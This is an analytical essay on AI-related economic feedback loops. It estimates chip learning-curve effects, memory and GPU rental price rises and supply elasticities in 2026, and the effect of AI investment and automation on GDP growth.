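AI buyers have contributed little to experience with advanced logic, since phones, computers and other products used almost 90% of the wafers and AI used only 11%. If AI's share of cumulative production is the same, removing it would raise the cost by less than 4%, even with a 20% learning rate. AI's share is growing quickly, though. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a forecast that AI will take about 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. But part of that capacity is available because demand for smartphones has weakened. Switching a factory from phone chips to AI chips doesn't increase the number of wafers it processes,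 so it adds far less experience than building a new factory would.

Packaging starts from a much smaller cumulative output. If TSMC had processed 250,000 CoWoS wafers before 2024, its reported capacity would put the cumulative total at about 560,000 by the end of 2024, 1.2 million by the end of 2025 and 2.2 million by the end of 2026. That is slightly more than three doublings in three years. At a 20% learning rate, the cost of packaging would halve, but packaging makes up only 15% of component cost, so total component cost would fall by about 8%.

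Learning could matter most for HBM. Sales in 2025 were nearly twice those of 2024, so cumulative sales more than doubled during 2025 if all sales before 2024 came to less than $17 billion. But dollar sales are a poor measure of experience when prices are changing. The ordinary memory chips inside an HBM stack also belong to a very old industry, so makers have more to learn about stacking the chips than about making them. Each new generation of HBM brings new problems too, and Irwin and Klenow found that learning in the memory chip industry carried over only weakly from one generation to the next.

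These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. For each component, multiply its share of cost by AI's share of production, then add the results:

0.63 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.135 × 0.11 ≈ 0.72

Multiplying 0.72 by b gives the elasticity of component cost with respect to cumulative AI production. The result is 0.23 with Irwin and Klenow's b of 0.32, and 0.11 if half of their effect was a time trend. The calculation assumes that AI's share of cumulative production equals its share in 2025, and that all three components have the same learning rate. It measures production in wafers and memory rather than FLOP, because making a chip that is twice as fast doesn't give the factory twice as much practice.

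Chip prices may fall by a smaller percentage than component costs. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, roughly a quarter of the $196 billion that Epoch AI's data imply buyers spent on AI chips. If sellers lower their prices by the amount they save, the elasticity for buyers is only 0.03 to 0.06. If prices stay at a fixed multiple of component cost, it is the full 0.11 to 0.23. The invented loop strength of 0.2 is therefore near the top of the plausible range. In the earlier acceleration test, the learning loop would raise the total from 1.05 to 1.07 at a strength of 0.05, and to 1.16 at 0.2.

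### Data that would narrow the range

Manufacturers could narrow this range by publishing quarterly yields and unit costs for each process. Outsiders could then distinguish a fall in cost from a change in profit margin, which they can't do from prices alone, and compare components. If learning from AI demand is strong, the costs of HBM and packaging should have fallen faster than their earlier trends when AI orders surged, and the cost of advanced logic should have changed much less.

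Researchers also need more changes in demand that are unrelated to cost. A small one occurred at the end of 2024, when American export controls largely closed the Chinese market for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the world market shrank from $7.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then recovered. One quarter is too short for a good test, and a change of product generation affected sales at the same time. A long slump in AI spending would be much more informative. If unit costs kept falling at the old rate after orders collapsed, most of the decline would have come from outside progress. If they fell more slowly in proportion to the lost production, forecasters would have good reason to include a strong learning loop.

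## Does rising demand make compute scarcer and dearer?

A 1% increase in AI companies' cumulative chip purchases probably lowers chip prices by less than 0.25% through what manufacturers learn from producing more. While factories are full, extra demand can raise prices by much more than that. The size of the rise depends on how readily suppliers can increase production, and chip makers can add little output within a month but a great deal within five years.

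### A 50% rise in demand

The supply elasticity is the percentage increase in the quantity suppliers offer when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage fall in the quantity buyers want for the same price rise. If demand shifts upwards, the price rises until the extra quantity on offer equals the extra quantity that buyers still want. In logarithmic units:

supply elasticity × price change = demand shift − demand elasticity × price change

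Solving for the price change gives:

price change = demand shift ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose buyers want 50% more compute at the old price, a shift of log 1.5, or 0.405, and the demand elasticity is 1.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in quantity | Strength of the scarcity loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 14% | −2 |
| 2 | 14% | 31% | −0.5 |
| 5 | 7% | 40% | −0.2 |

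Spending rises by 50% in every row, because a demand elasticity of 1 means that buyers' budgets don't depend on the price. The supply elasticity determines how much of the extra money buys more compute and how much goes into higher prices. The loop strength is −1 divided by the supply elasticity, so the −0.5 in the earlier examples corresponds to a supply elasticity of 2.

A constant elasticity is an approximation, since extra output gets harder to produce as factories fill up (GATE's adjustment costs represent this). The elasticity also grows the longer suppliers have to respond. In the first weeks, they can sell from inventory and run machines longer. Within a year they can convert production lines, and after about two years they can open new factories. The top and bottom rows could therefore describe the same industry a few years apart.

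### From lithography machines to power

An AI data centre needs logic chips, memory, packaging, a building and electricity, and a shortage of any one can delay the rest.

| Stage | Time to expand | Does it limit supply in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | years; planned capacity growth of 30% in 2027 | partly, with a larger shortfall likely in 2027 and 2028 |
| Advanced wafers | about 1.5 to 2 years for a new factory | yes |
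| Memory, including HBM | months to convert lines, about two years or more for a factory | yes, and probably the most |
| Advanced packaging | about a year to double capacity | yes |
| Data centres | roughly one to three years | in some cases |
| Power | often several years for a grid connection, less with on-site generators | in some places |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on wafers. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML plans to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. Increases of 30% in each of the next two years would bring that to about 110 in 2028, but ASML now expects even this to fall short of demand. Its chief executive said that leading chip makers expect demand for their own products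 to exceed supply until at least 2028.

Chip makers can get some extra output without waiting for new machines. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and a model due in early 2027 will handle 260 an hour instead of 230. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, according to a transcript of its October earnings call (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once that process reaches its target, but this time it is building more 3-nanometre factories. One in Taiwan, announced on the call, should start production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the call. Others should open in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

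Packaging capacity has expanded faster than wafer production, but TSMC still can't meet demand for packaging. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying CoWoS packaging remains in short supply despite large capacity increases every year.

AI's share of each stage helps explain why memory prices have risen so much. AI chips used only 11–12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so TSMC could give AI more wafers by giving phones fewer. If AI's use of these wafers starts at 12% of capacity and doubles every year, while total capacity grows by 30% a year, AI would take 44% of the total after three years and need more than all of it after five. Chip makers can divert capacity from other customers for several years, but supply becomes much less elastic when there is none left to divert.

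AI already takes over 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so little is left to divert from other uses. Memory makers can still make more HBM by converting ordinary DRAM lines, but this makes memory scarcer for phones, PCs and standard servers. Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* (2026), citing the market research firm TrendForce, lists components, packaging and testing among the limits on server memory, so factory space is not the only constraint.

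Nvidia may respond by using less memory per chip. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that the company is considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. The same amount of memory would then supply 50% more processors, each with a third less memory. The cost per gigabit would rise by 10–20%, because each stack needs a base chip however many layers it has. Redesigns like this make the supply of processing power more elastic than the supply of memory, though the chips would be worse at running very large models.

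The evidence on data centres and power is mixed. Microsoft recently lowered its capital spending plan after delays in capacity from outside suppliers. But when TSMC sent its own staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres, they found cloud companies well prepared. TSMC has reason to reassure investors, though it would also lose heavily if it built factories for chips that customers could not install and power. TrendForce expects power limits to matter more in 2028.

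If power were the main limit, undelivered or idle chips would pile up and chip makers would have to cut their prices, while rents for chips already running would rise. In late 2026 both rents and memory prices are rising, so hardware still looks like the tighter limit overall.

### Prices in late 2026

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually for a quarter at a time. IT之家, citing TrendForce, puts the rise in DRAM contract prices at about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with about 20% expected in the fourth. Together, these increases would make DRAM about three times as expensive in the fourth quarter as in the first.

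Other summaries of TrendForce's research give somewhat lower figures for the fourth quarter. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) gives 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for DRAM including HBM. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives 15–20% for NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off.

The average buyer seems to have paid less than these contract prices suggest. DRAM makers' revenue rose by 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion, so the average price can't have risen by 40% unless they sold less memory. Long-term agreements probably explain much of the difference, since nearly half of all purchases now have a price cap.

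Rental prices for AI chips fell early in the year, then rose. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rents dropped to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and recovered from the spring. By late October, the H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, the B200 120% more and the H100 35% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but it took them from a separate data provider.

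The latest prices, for 28 November, are $2.95 an hour for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't name its index, and measures of rental prices can differ a lot. In mid-October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of $2.74 from completed rentals with a median advertised price of $3.53, which is 29% higher.

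Renters were paying 2.3 times as much for the H200 as for the H100, a gap too large to be explained by measurement alone. Both have the same processor, but the H200 has about 75% more memory, and its memory is faster. The shortage therefore seems to be more of memory attached to a processor than of processing power.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies will spend 98% more on capex in 2026 than in 2025, and another 50% more in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If total spending is 100 in 2026 and 150 in 2027, spending on memory rises from 47 to 102 and spending on everything else falls from 53 to 48. On this forecast, cloud companies would spend about 9% less on processors, buildings and power equipment combined in 2027, even though their total spending would rise by 50%.

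A high price at the end of one year also raises the next year's average, which matters for annual forecasts. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives expected price increases of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% for the four quarters of 2027. With the midpoints of those ranges and the increases already reported for 2026, the average contract price would still be about 60% higher in 2027 than in 2026.

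GPU server prices had risen by at least 20–30%, which allows a rough estimate of the supply elasticity for whole servers. If cloud companies' spending rises by 98% and server prices by 25%, they buy 58% more servers. The supply elasticity is then log 1.58 ÷ log 1.25, or about 2, which gives a loop strength of about −0.5. The elasticity is 2.7 if prices rise by 20% and 1.6 if they rise by 30%.

I treat these as upper limits for the response within a year. Some of the extra servers came from factories that chip makers had ordered before 2026 and would have opened anyway. Capex also includes buildings, and server prices may rise further.

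### Production costs and profit margins

The learning loop can be working even when chip prices rise, because a shortage can raise prices while learning lowers production costs. Suppose a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $25,000, for a gross margin of 68% (the share of the price left after production costs). A year later, better yields have cut the cost by 12.5% to $7,000, but a shortage has raised the price by 20% to $30,000, and the margin has grown to 77%.

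ASML's gross margin rose from 51.6% to 57.5% in a year, partly because upgrades sold well. It has also negotiated higher prices for new machines with its main customers, and the increases will take full effect in 2028. TSMC's margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, even though its new 2-nanometre process and overseas factories reduced it. TSMC expects the overseas factories to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its margin in the next few years, compared with almost 2 in 2026. Some of the new capacity will therefore cost more to run than the old, so prices may not return to their earlier level when it opens.

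Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company expects only 71–72% the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), which means production costs would rise from about 25 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. More expensive memory is a likely cause. If so, some of the profit from the shortage is moving from Nvidia to memory makers, and Nvidia's customers aren't paying the whole cost increase.

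Who receives this profit matters to a forecast. A memory maker might spend it on the factory that ends the shortage, but profit that goes to a company whose own stage of production has no shortage may do nothing to increase supply.

### How shortages turn into gluts

Suppose memory makers have a capacity of 100 and a normal price of 1. Buyers' total budget rises permanently from 100 to 150, and a new factory takes two years to build. Each year the makers order enough capacity to cover the shortfall at the normal price, without counting what their competitors already have under construction.

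| Year | Capacity | Price | New capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.50 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.75 | 0 |

The orders from year 0 would have been enough, but no new factory has opened by year 1, so the makers order the same capacity again. From year 3, the price is 25% below normal. If budgets stop growing, it is still that low in year 5, because factories keep running as long as the price covers their running costs. The same spending therefore raises the price by 50% for two years and later lowers it by 25%.

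The last memory cycle followed this pattern. During the pandemic, people bought more PCs and phones, cloud companies bought more servers, and memory makers expanded. In 2022, sales of PCs and phones fell, customers used up their stocks of memory instead of ordering more, and prices collapsed. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the three largest makers, suffered heavy losses in 2023 and cut production and investment, which probably left them less prepared for the AI boom.

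Buyers can make the cycle worse by ordering early. Megaobzor reports that PC makers expect a memory shortage in 2027, so they are still increasing their purchases even though higher component costs are hurting their sales. These orders look like demand to memory makers, but they will disappear as soon as buyers stop worrying about a shortage.

TrendForce already expects DRAM contract prices to fall, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026). In its main scenario, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028, as new capacity opens and growth in server shipments slows. In its pessimistic scenario, server makers cut orders, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. That scenario also assumes tighter American export controls and less investment by neoclouds, companies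 that specialise in renting out AI chips.

Long-term contracts shift the loss in a slump from the supplier to the buyer. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from memory contracts lasting several years. Guaranteed sales make it less risky for a memory maker to build a factory. If demand fell, Nvidia would have to pay for memory it couldn't use, but other buyers could still get cheap memory from the new factory.

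Without overshoot, the same spending is less likely to make compute cheaper after five years. In the earlier table, a 50% demand shift raises the price by 31% at first and by 7% once supply becomes elastic. If the quantity stays 40% higher and cumulative production eventually rises by 40% too, the learning estimates in the previous section imply that the price would fall by up to 7%, which would almost cancel the remaining increase. The price would clearly fall in the long run only with overshoot, or with chip research that the extra sales helped to fund.

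### A brake on AI progress, or the money for more chips?

On one interpretation, scarcity slows the revenue loop. If AI budgets tripled every year and the supply elasticity stayed at 2, compute purchases would grow only 2.1-fold a year, ignoring improvements in chip design, because the price would rise by 44% a year. A forecast that assumed compute purchases tripled along with budgets would overestimate annual purchases by a factor of about three after three years.

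On the other reading, high prices provide both the money and the incentive to add capacity. Ignoring a possible glut, if the supply elasticity rose to 5, the same budgets would buy 2.5 times as much compute each year. TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion on capex in 2026, up from an earlier plan of $52–56 billion, and significantly more over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. It has nearly 20 factories under way and says it doesn't want to leave business to competitors.

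But suppliers with few competitors may prefer high prices to high output, and memory makers' losses in 2023 may make them cautious about expanding. ASML could keep raising prices for a long time before another company could build an EUV machine. Even a supplier that wants to expand may have to wait for its own suppliers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its sales forecast in October without raising its 2026 capex budget, and the company has called the supply of equipment tight.

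The evidence suggests that rising demand will make compute scarcer and more expensive in 2026 and 2027. Most of the new factories will open too late to help, and higher memory prices are absorbing much of the extra spending. The expansion under way makes a severe, lasting shortage less likely by 2030 if AI spending continues.

Prices on long leases are weak evidence of what rents suppliers expect. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a Chinese provider asking 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease, compared with 87,000 in another quote for one year. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) compares that one-year price with four- and five-year contracts from August at 75,000–76,000 yuan, although the terms differ. A discount for longer leases suggests that providers expect rents to fall. But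 3% is very little for a chip that will be about nine years old when the lease ends, so the latest quote doesn't suggest that the provider expects an early glut. Both October figures are asking prices, and export controls make the Chinese market unusual.

### Which figures would settle it

The most useful figures would be quarterly shipments for each component, measured in wafers and gigabits instead of dollars. If memory prices rose 2.8-fold and shipments rose 25%, the supply elasticity would be only about 0.2, or less if some of that increase would have happened anyway. If shipments start growing much faster in 2027 and 2028 while prices level off, high prices will have led producers to expand supply. If prices stay high and shipments keep growing at the old rate, supply constraints are stronger than planned capacity suggests.

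A fall in prices alone would not show whether rising demand makes compute scarcer and more expensive, because prices fall both when buyers cut their spending and when new factories open. Shipments fall in the first case but rise in the second. Forecasters would also need to know how much memory and how many unused chips buyers hold, since early orders can make demand look stronger than it is.

Companies could publish the planned and actual opening dates of each new factory and data centre, along with the share of capacity in use. Longer delays would mean supply responds more slowly than the planned dates suggest. Data on chips unused for lack of electricity would show whether power had become the main limit. If it had, more chip factories would add little usable compute.

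## Does AI below human level raise economic output?

The output loop can speed up AI progress only if AI raises output before it can replace people at most work. AI can add to GDP in two ways. Building data centres raises GDP at once, because national accounts count the spending as investment. Using AI may also help workers produce more per hour. Only the second effect depends on what AI can do, since a data centre counts as the same investment even if nobody uses it.

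### Data centres as investment

Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to US growth range from about a tenth to nearly all of it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information processing technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). S&P Global attributed 80% of the growth in private domestic demand over the same months to data centres and other high-tech spending, but that measure leaves out trade, government spending and inventories. The research firm Pantheon attributed only 0.3 percentage points, or 12%, of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

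Much of the disagreement is about imports. GDP is consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports, minus imports. Suppose a company buys a server for $100,000, of which $80,000 pays for foreign parts and assembly. Investment rises by $100,000 and imports by $80,000, so GDP rises by $20,000. Statisticians subtract the import because the investment figure includes work done abroad, not because the import makes the economy smaller.

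Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), made this correction in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers go to households, they first multiply these imports by capital goods' share of total capital and consumer goods imports, and do the same for exports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), written for the bank ING, compares several definitions for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) covers the third quarter.

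| Period | Source | AI-related investment | After subtracting net imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | about 1.2 points | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44% or 50% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | about as large as AI-related imports | close to zero, leaving out buildings |

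Knightley's 50% includes all information processing equipment, even photocopiers and medical instruments. The 44% covers only computers and software. He considers 36% the fairest figure and rounds it down to a third, because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. (For the first quarter, Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the Federal Reserve estimate as 0.63 of 1.6 points. GDP revisions probably explain the difference, and the share is similar.)

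Shares of growth can also mislead when growth is weak. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of only 0.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025. AI investment's 0.14 points made up most of that, although AI investment contributed five times as much in the following quarter. Timing adds more noise, because a server that arrives in December and goes into a data centre in January counts as an import in one quarter and as AI investment in the next. Inventories offset this mismatch in total GDP but not in the AI categories.

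None of these calculations estimates how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Builders, electricity and loans that went to data centres might have gone to other projects. Knightley reports that other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row, and suggests that technology spending displaced it. But AI has also raised share prices, and shareholders spend more when they are richer. He puts this extra spending at about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP, but he attributes the entire rise in households' financial assets since late 2022 to AI.

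Investment also has to keep growing to add to growth. If companies spend 2% of GDP on data centres both this year and next, the spending contributes only its share of ordinary growth. Banks expect US growth to slow as growth in AI investment passes its peak. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports forecasts of 1.9% to 2.5% for 2027, compared with 2.6% for 2026.

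Imports don't matter for MTAIR's model because it ties budgets to world GDP, and a chip made in Taiwan still adds to world output. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta nearly double their capital spending in 2026, to about $730 billion, the increase is about $350 billion, or 0.3% of world output. Part of that increase only reflects higher prices. The spending therefore adds a little to world output, but the amount depends on AI companies' budgets rather than their systems' abilities.

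### Counting tasks and savings

Economists usually estimate the effect of using AI from the tasks it makes cheaper:

output gain = share of tasks affected × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

The last factor is included because wages are only part of a product's cost. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). About 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, were exposed to AI or to software built on it. He expected companies to find AI profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He set the saving at 27%, the average from an experiment on customer support (14%) and one on business writing (40%). Labour's share of costs in the affected industries was 57%.

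0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

Productivity would therefore be 0.7% higher after ten years, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to just over 0.5%, because both experiments had studied tasks that are easy to learn and to check. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity because companies would invest more. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, gives Acemoglu's range for the increase in GDP growth as 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points. In Sytsma's own simulations, AI adds 0.2 points if it remains a tool that helps people work.

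The inputs are easy to dispute, especially the 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a system built for one purpose. A language model needs much less adaptation, so companies might find it profitable for many more tasks. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence differently, and got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. Inputs of 68% exposure, 80% profitable adoption, a 40% saving and the same 57% reproduce their upper figure. Also in 2024, OECD economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points of productivity growth a year. Goldman Sachs had suggested in 2023 about 1.5 points a year for the decade after AI came into wide use, assuming AI could automate about a quarter of current work.

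Goldman Sachs has also looked for the effect in actual data, and has found much less so far. Fortune (2025) reports the bank's estimate that AI had added 0.1 percentage points a year to measured growth since 2022, or 0.3 points after its economists corrected for output they think the official figures miss. Both estimates include the effects of investment in AI as well as its use.

Even optimistic estimates imply that the output loop speeds up AI progress only slightly. In Aghion and Bunel's highest case, AI raises output by 12.4% over ten years. If the AI budget grew in proportion, the extra money would bring any given level of effective compute forward by about seven weeks if effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, and by less than three weeks at the faster rates since 2020.

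These estimates leave out products and discoveries that nobody could make before. They also describe small savings on existing work, whereas an AI system that does a task alone at almost no cost saves far more than 27%.

### What remaining human work allows

How much AI raises output depends on how strongly scarce human work limits production, which Davidson's takeoff model represents with the parameter ρ. Economists often express this as an elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67, so an elasticity of 0.5 is slightly more pessimistic.

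Let f be the automated share of tasks, a the amount of AI work on each automated task, and h the amount of human work on each remaining one. Before automation, every task gets one unit of human work and output is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the CES formula becomes:

output = 1 ÷ [f ÷ a + (1 − f) ÷ h]

If AI work is free and unlimited, f ÷ a falls to zero and output is h ÷ (1 − f). The number of workers is fixed, but those who used to do the automated tasks can move to the others, which raises h to 1 ÷ (1 − f). The highest possible output is therefore:

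maximum output = 1 ÷ (1 − f)²

| Automated share of tasks | Maximum output if nobody moves | Maximum output if everyone moves | Extra growth a year, if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times | 2.3% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 26% |

If AI entirely took over the 4.6% of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate, the maximum gain would be 9.9%. His 27% saving on those tasks gives a gain of 1.2% before adjusting for labour's share. Much of the gap between pessimists and optimists therefore comes from whether they expect AI to help people with tasks or take them over, and not only from how many tasks they expect it to affect.

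Most of the possible gain in output comes after most tasks are automated. Automating the first 20% of tasks adds at most 0.56 times the original output, while going from 80% to 90% adds 75 times. Only the upper rows of the table apply to feedback that happens before human-level AI. At 20% automation, a budget that is a fixed share of output grows by at most 56%, which brings effective compute forward by about six months at Cotra's growth rates. At 50% automation, the shift is about 20 months, which could matter to a forecast, but AI would first need to do half of all work.

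The upper limit doesn't explain why AI has had so little effect on output so far. Even GATE's starting share of 10% would allow a gain of up to 23%, far more than the gain to date. Bottlenecks would become the main obstacle only after much more adoption.

The formula can overstate the gain because it assumes that workers are equally good at their new tasks and that machines and buildings never run short. If capital stayed fixed, as it can in GATE's production function, the fourfold gain at 50% would shrink to about 2.5 times. But the formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, so output can exceed the maximum if AI makes possible a drug or material that people couldn't have developed. An elasticity of 1 or more would remove the limit. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI across the whole economy, so 0.5 is only a reasonable assumption.

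### Could growth explode before full automation?

Some economists expect much larger effects, mostly from AI that can do nearly everything. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He argued that for most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because an economy with more output to invest can build more of them.

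In a 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible if AI can substitute for people across most work, but rejected high confidence in either direction. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) modeled the path to that point, with AI taking over increasingly complex tasks as compute grows. In their model, AI eventually does everything and growth surges if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be; otherwise, some work always remains for people.

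A simple calculation shows how much of this could happen earlier. Suppose output normally grows 2% a year with a constant population. AI now does a share f of labour's tasks, and the number of AI workers grows as fast as output because the economy keeps reinvesting. If tasks keep constant shares of income, as in a Cobb-Douglas function, steady growth becomes:

growth = 2% ÷ (1 − f)

Growth is 2.5% when 20% of tasks are automated, 4% at 50%, and 20% at 90%. It reaches 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, when about 93% of tasks are automated. So even with mild bottlenecks, the reinvestment loop on its own can't produce explosive growth until AI does almost all work.

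Reinvesting in AI raises growth less when bottlenecks are strong. Suppose half of all tasks are automated, AI work costs a hundredth as much as human work, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Only about 9% of spending then goes to the automated tasks, and reinvesting in more AI raises growth from 2% to 2.2%, rather than to 4%, because the economy already has plenty of what AI provides.

This calculation leaves out two effects that favour faster growth. AI might keep taking over new tasks quickly, which would produce a burst of growth on top of the steady rate. It might also improve research, which is why the network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues has a threshold of only 13% when bottlenecks are mild. The case for explosive growth before full automation therefore depends on AI improving research rather than doing ordinary work.

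Sceptics point out that electricity, engines and computers automated much work while American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. The usual reply is that earlier machines always left people with tasks that machines couldn't do, and that AI might not. This is a good reply about full automation, but until then people still have such tasks by definition, so history is a better guide to those earlier years. Slow adoption also matters most in those years.

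In 2021, William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching economic singularity, including a rise in capital's share of income. According to Sytsma, he concluded that a singularity was not imminent. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of US business output has since dropped to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. The theory predicts such a fall, but the share began falling long before generative AI, and chip companies' profits could lower it even if no workers were replaced.

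In Sytsma's simulations, autonomous AI agents that can replace people and copy themselves raise annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points more than AI tools do, with a median of 2.6. He notes that this is unsurprising, since his model limits the tool scenario to the growth of the human population. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning against applying growth rates from models of human-level AI to the years before it arrives.

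### Faster workers and final output

Experiments regularly find that AI makes individual workers faster. Customer-support agents in one study resolved about 14% more problems an hour, and software developers in trials at three companies completed about 26% more tasks with an AI coding assistant. Soto and colleagues find no matching change in aggregate productivity when they divide industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance, but the trend in each group has stayed roughly the same over time. If AI were responsible, the gap in growth rates should have widened as companies adopted it.

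One explanation is that the slower steps hold back the whole process, as they can in AI research. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a product, doubling the speed of writing lets a team release only about 18% more products. Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, reported in 2025 that developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes and completed 21% more tasks, but reviews took 91% longer. It found no clear improvement for companies as a whole. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. It still fits the explanation well, since the extra code piled up at review, which people had to do.

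The gains may also be concentrated in capabilities that do little for the output loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI companies could improve the narrow capabilities quickly and the broad ones slowly. The software loop would then strengthen without showing up in GDP.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. About 70% of the firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which dates the responses to between November 2025 and January 2026.

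The executives expected more from the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4%, output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%. That productivity gain is about 0.5% a year, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate and within the OECD's range. But only about half of it would become extra output at these firms, and the rest would let them employ fewer people. Output in the whole economy would rise by more than 0.8% if those workers found other jobs. The forecasts deserve some caution because executives who expected little from AI would have had less reason to buy it.

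The 70% figure also makes adoption look deeper than it is. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing quickly. Both results can be true if a firm counts as an adopter once anyone there uses AI.

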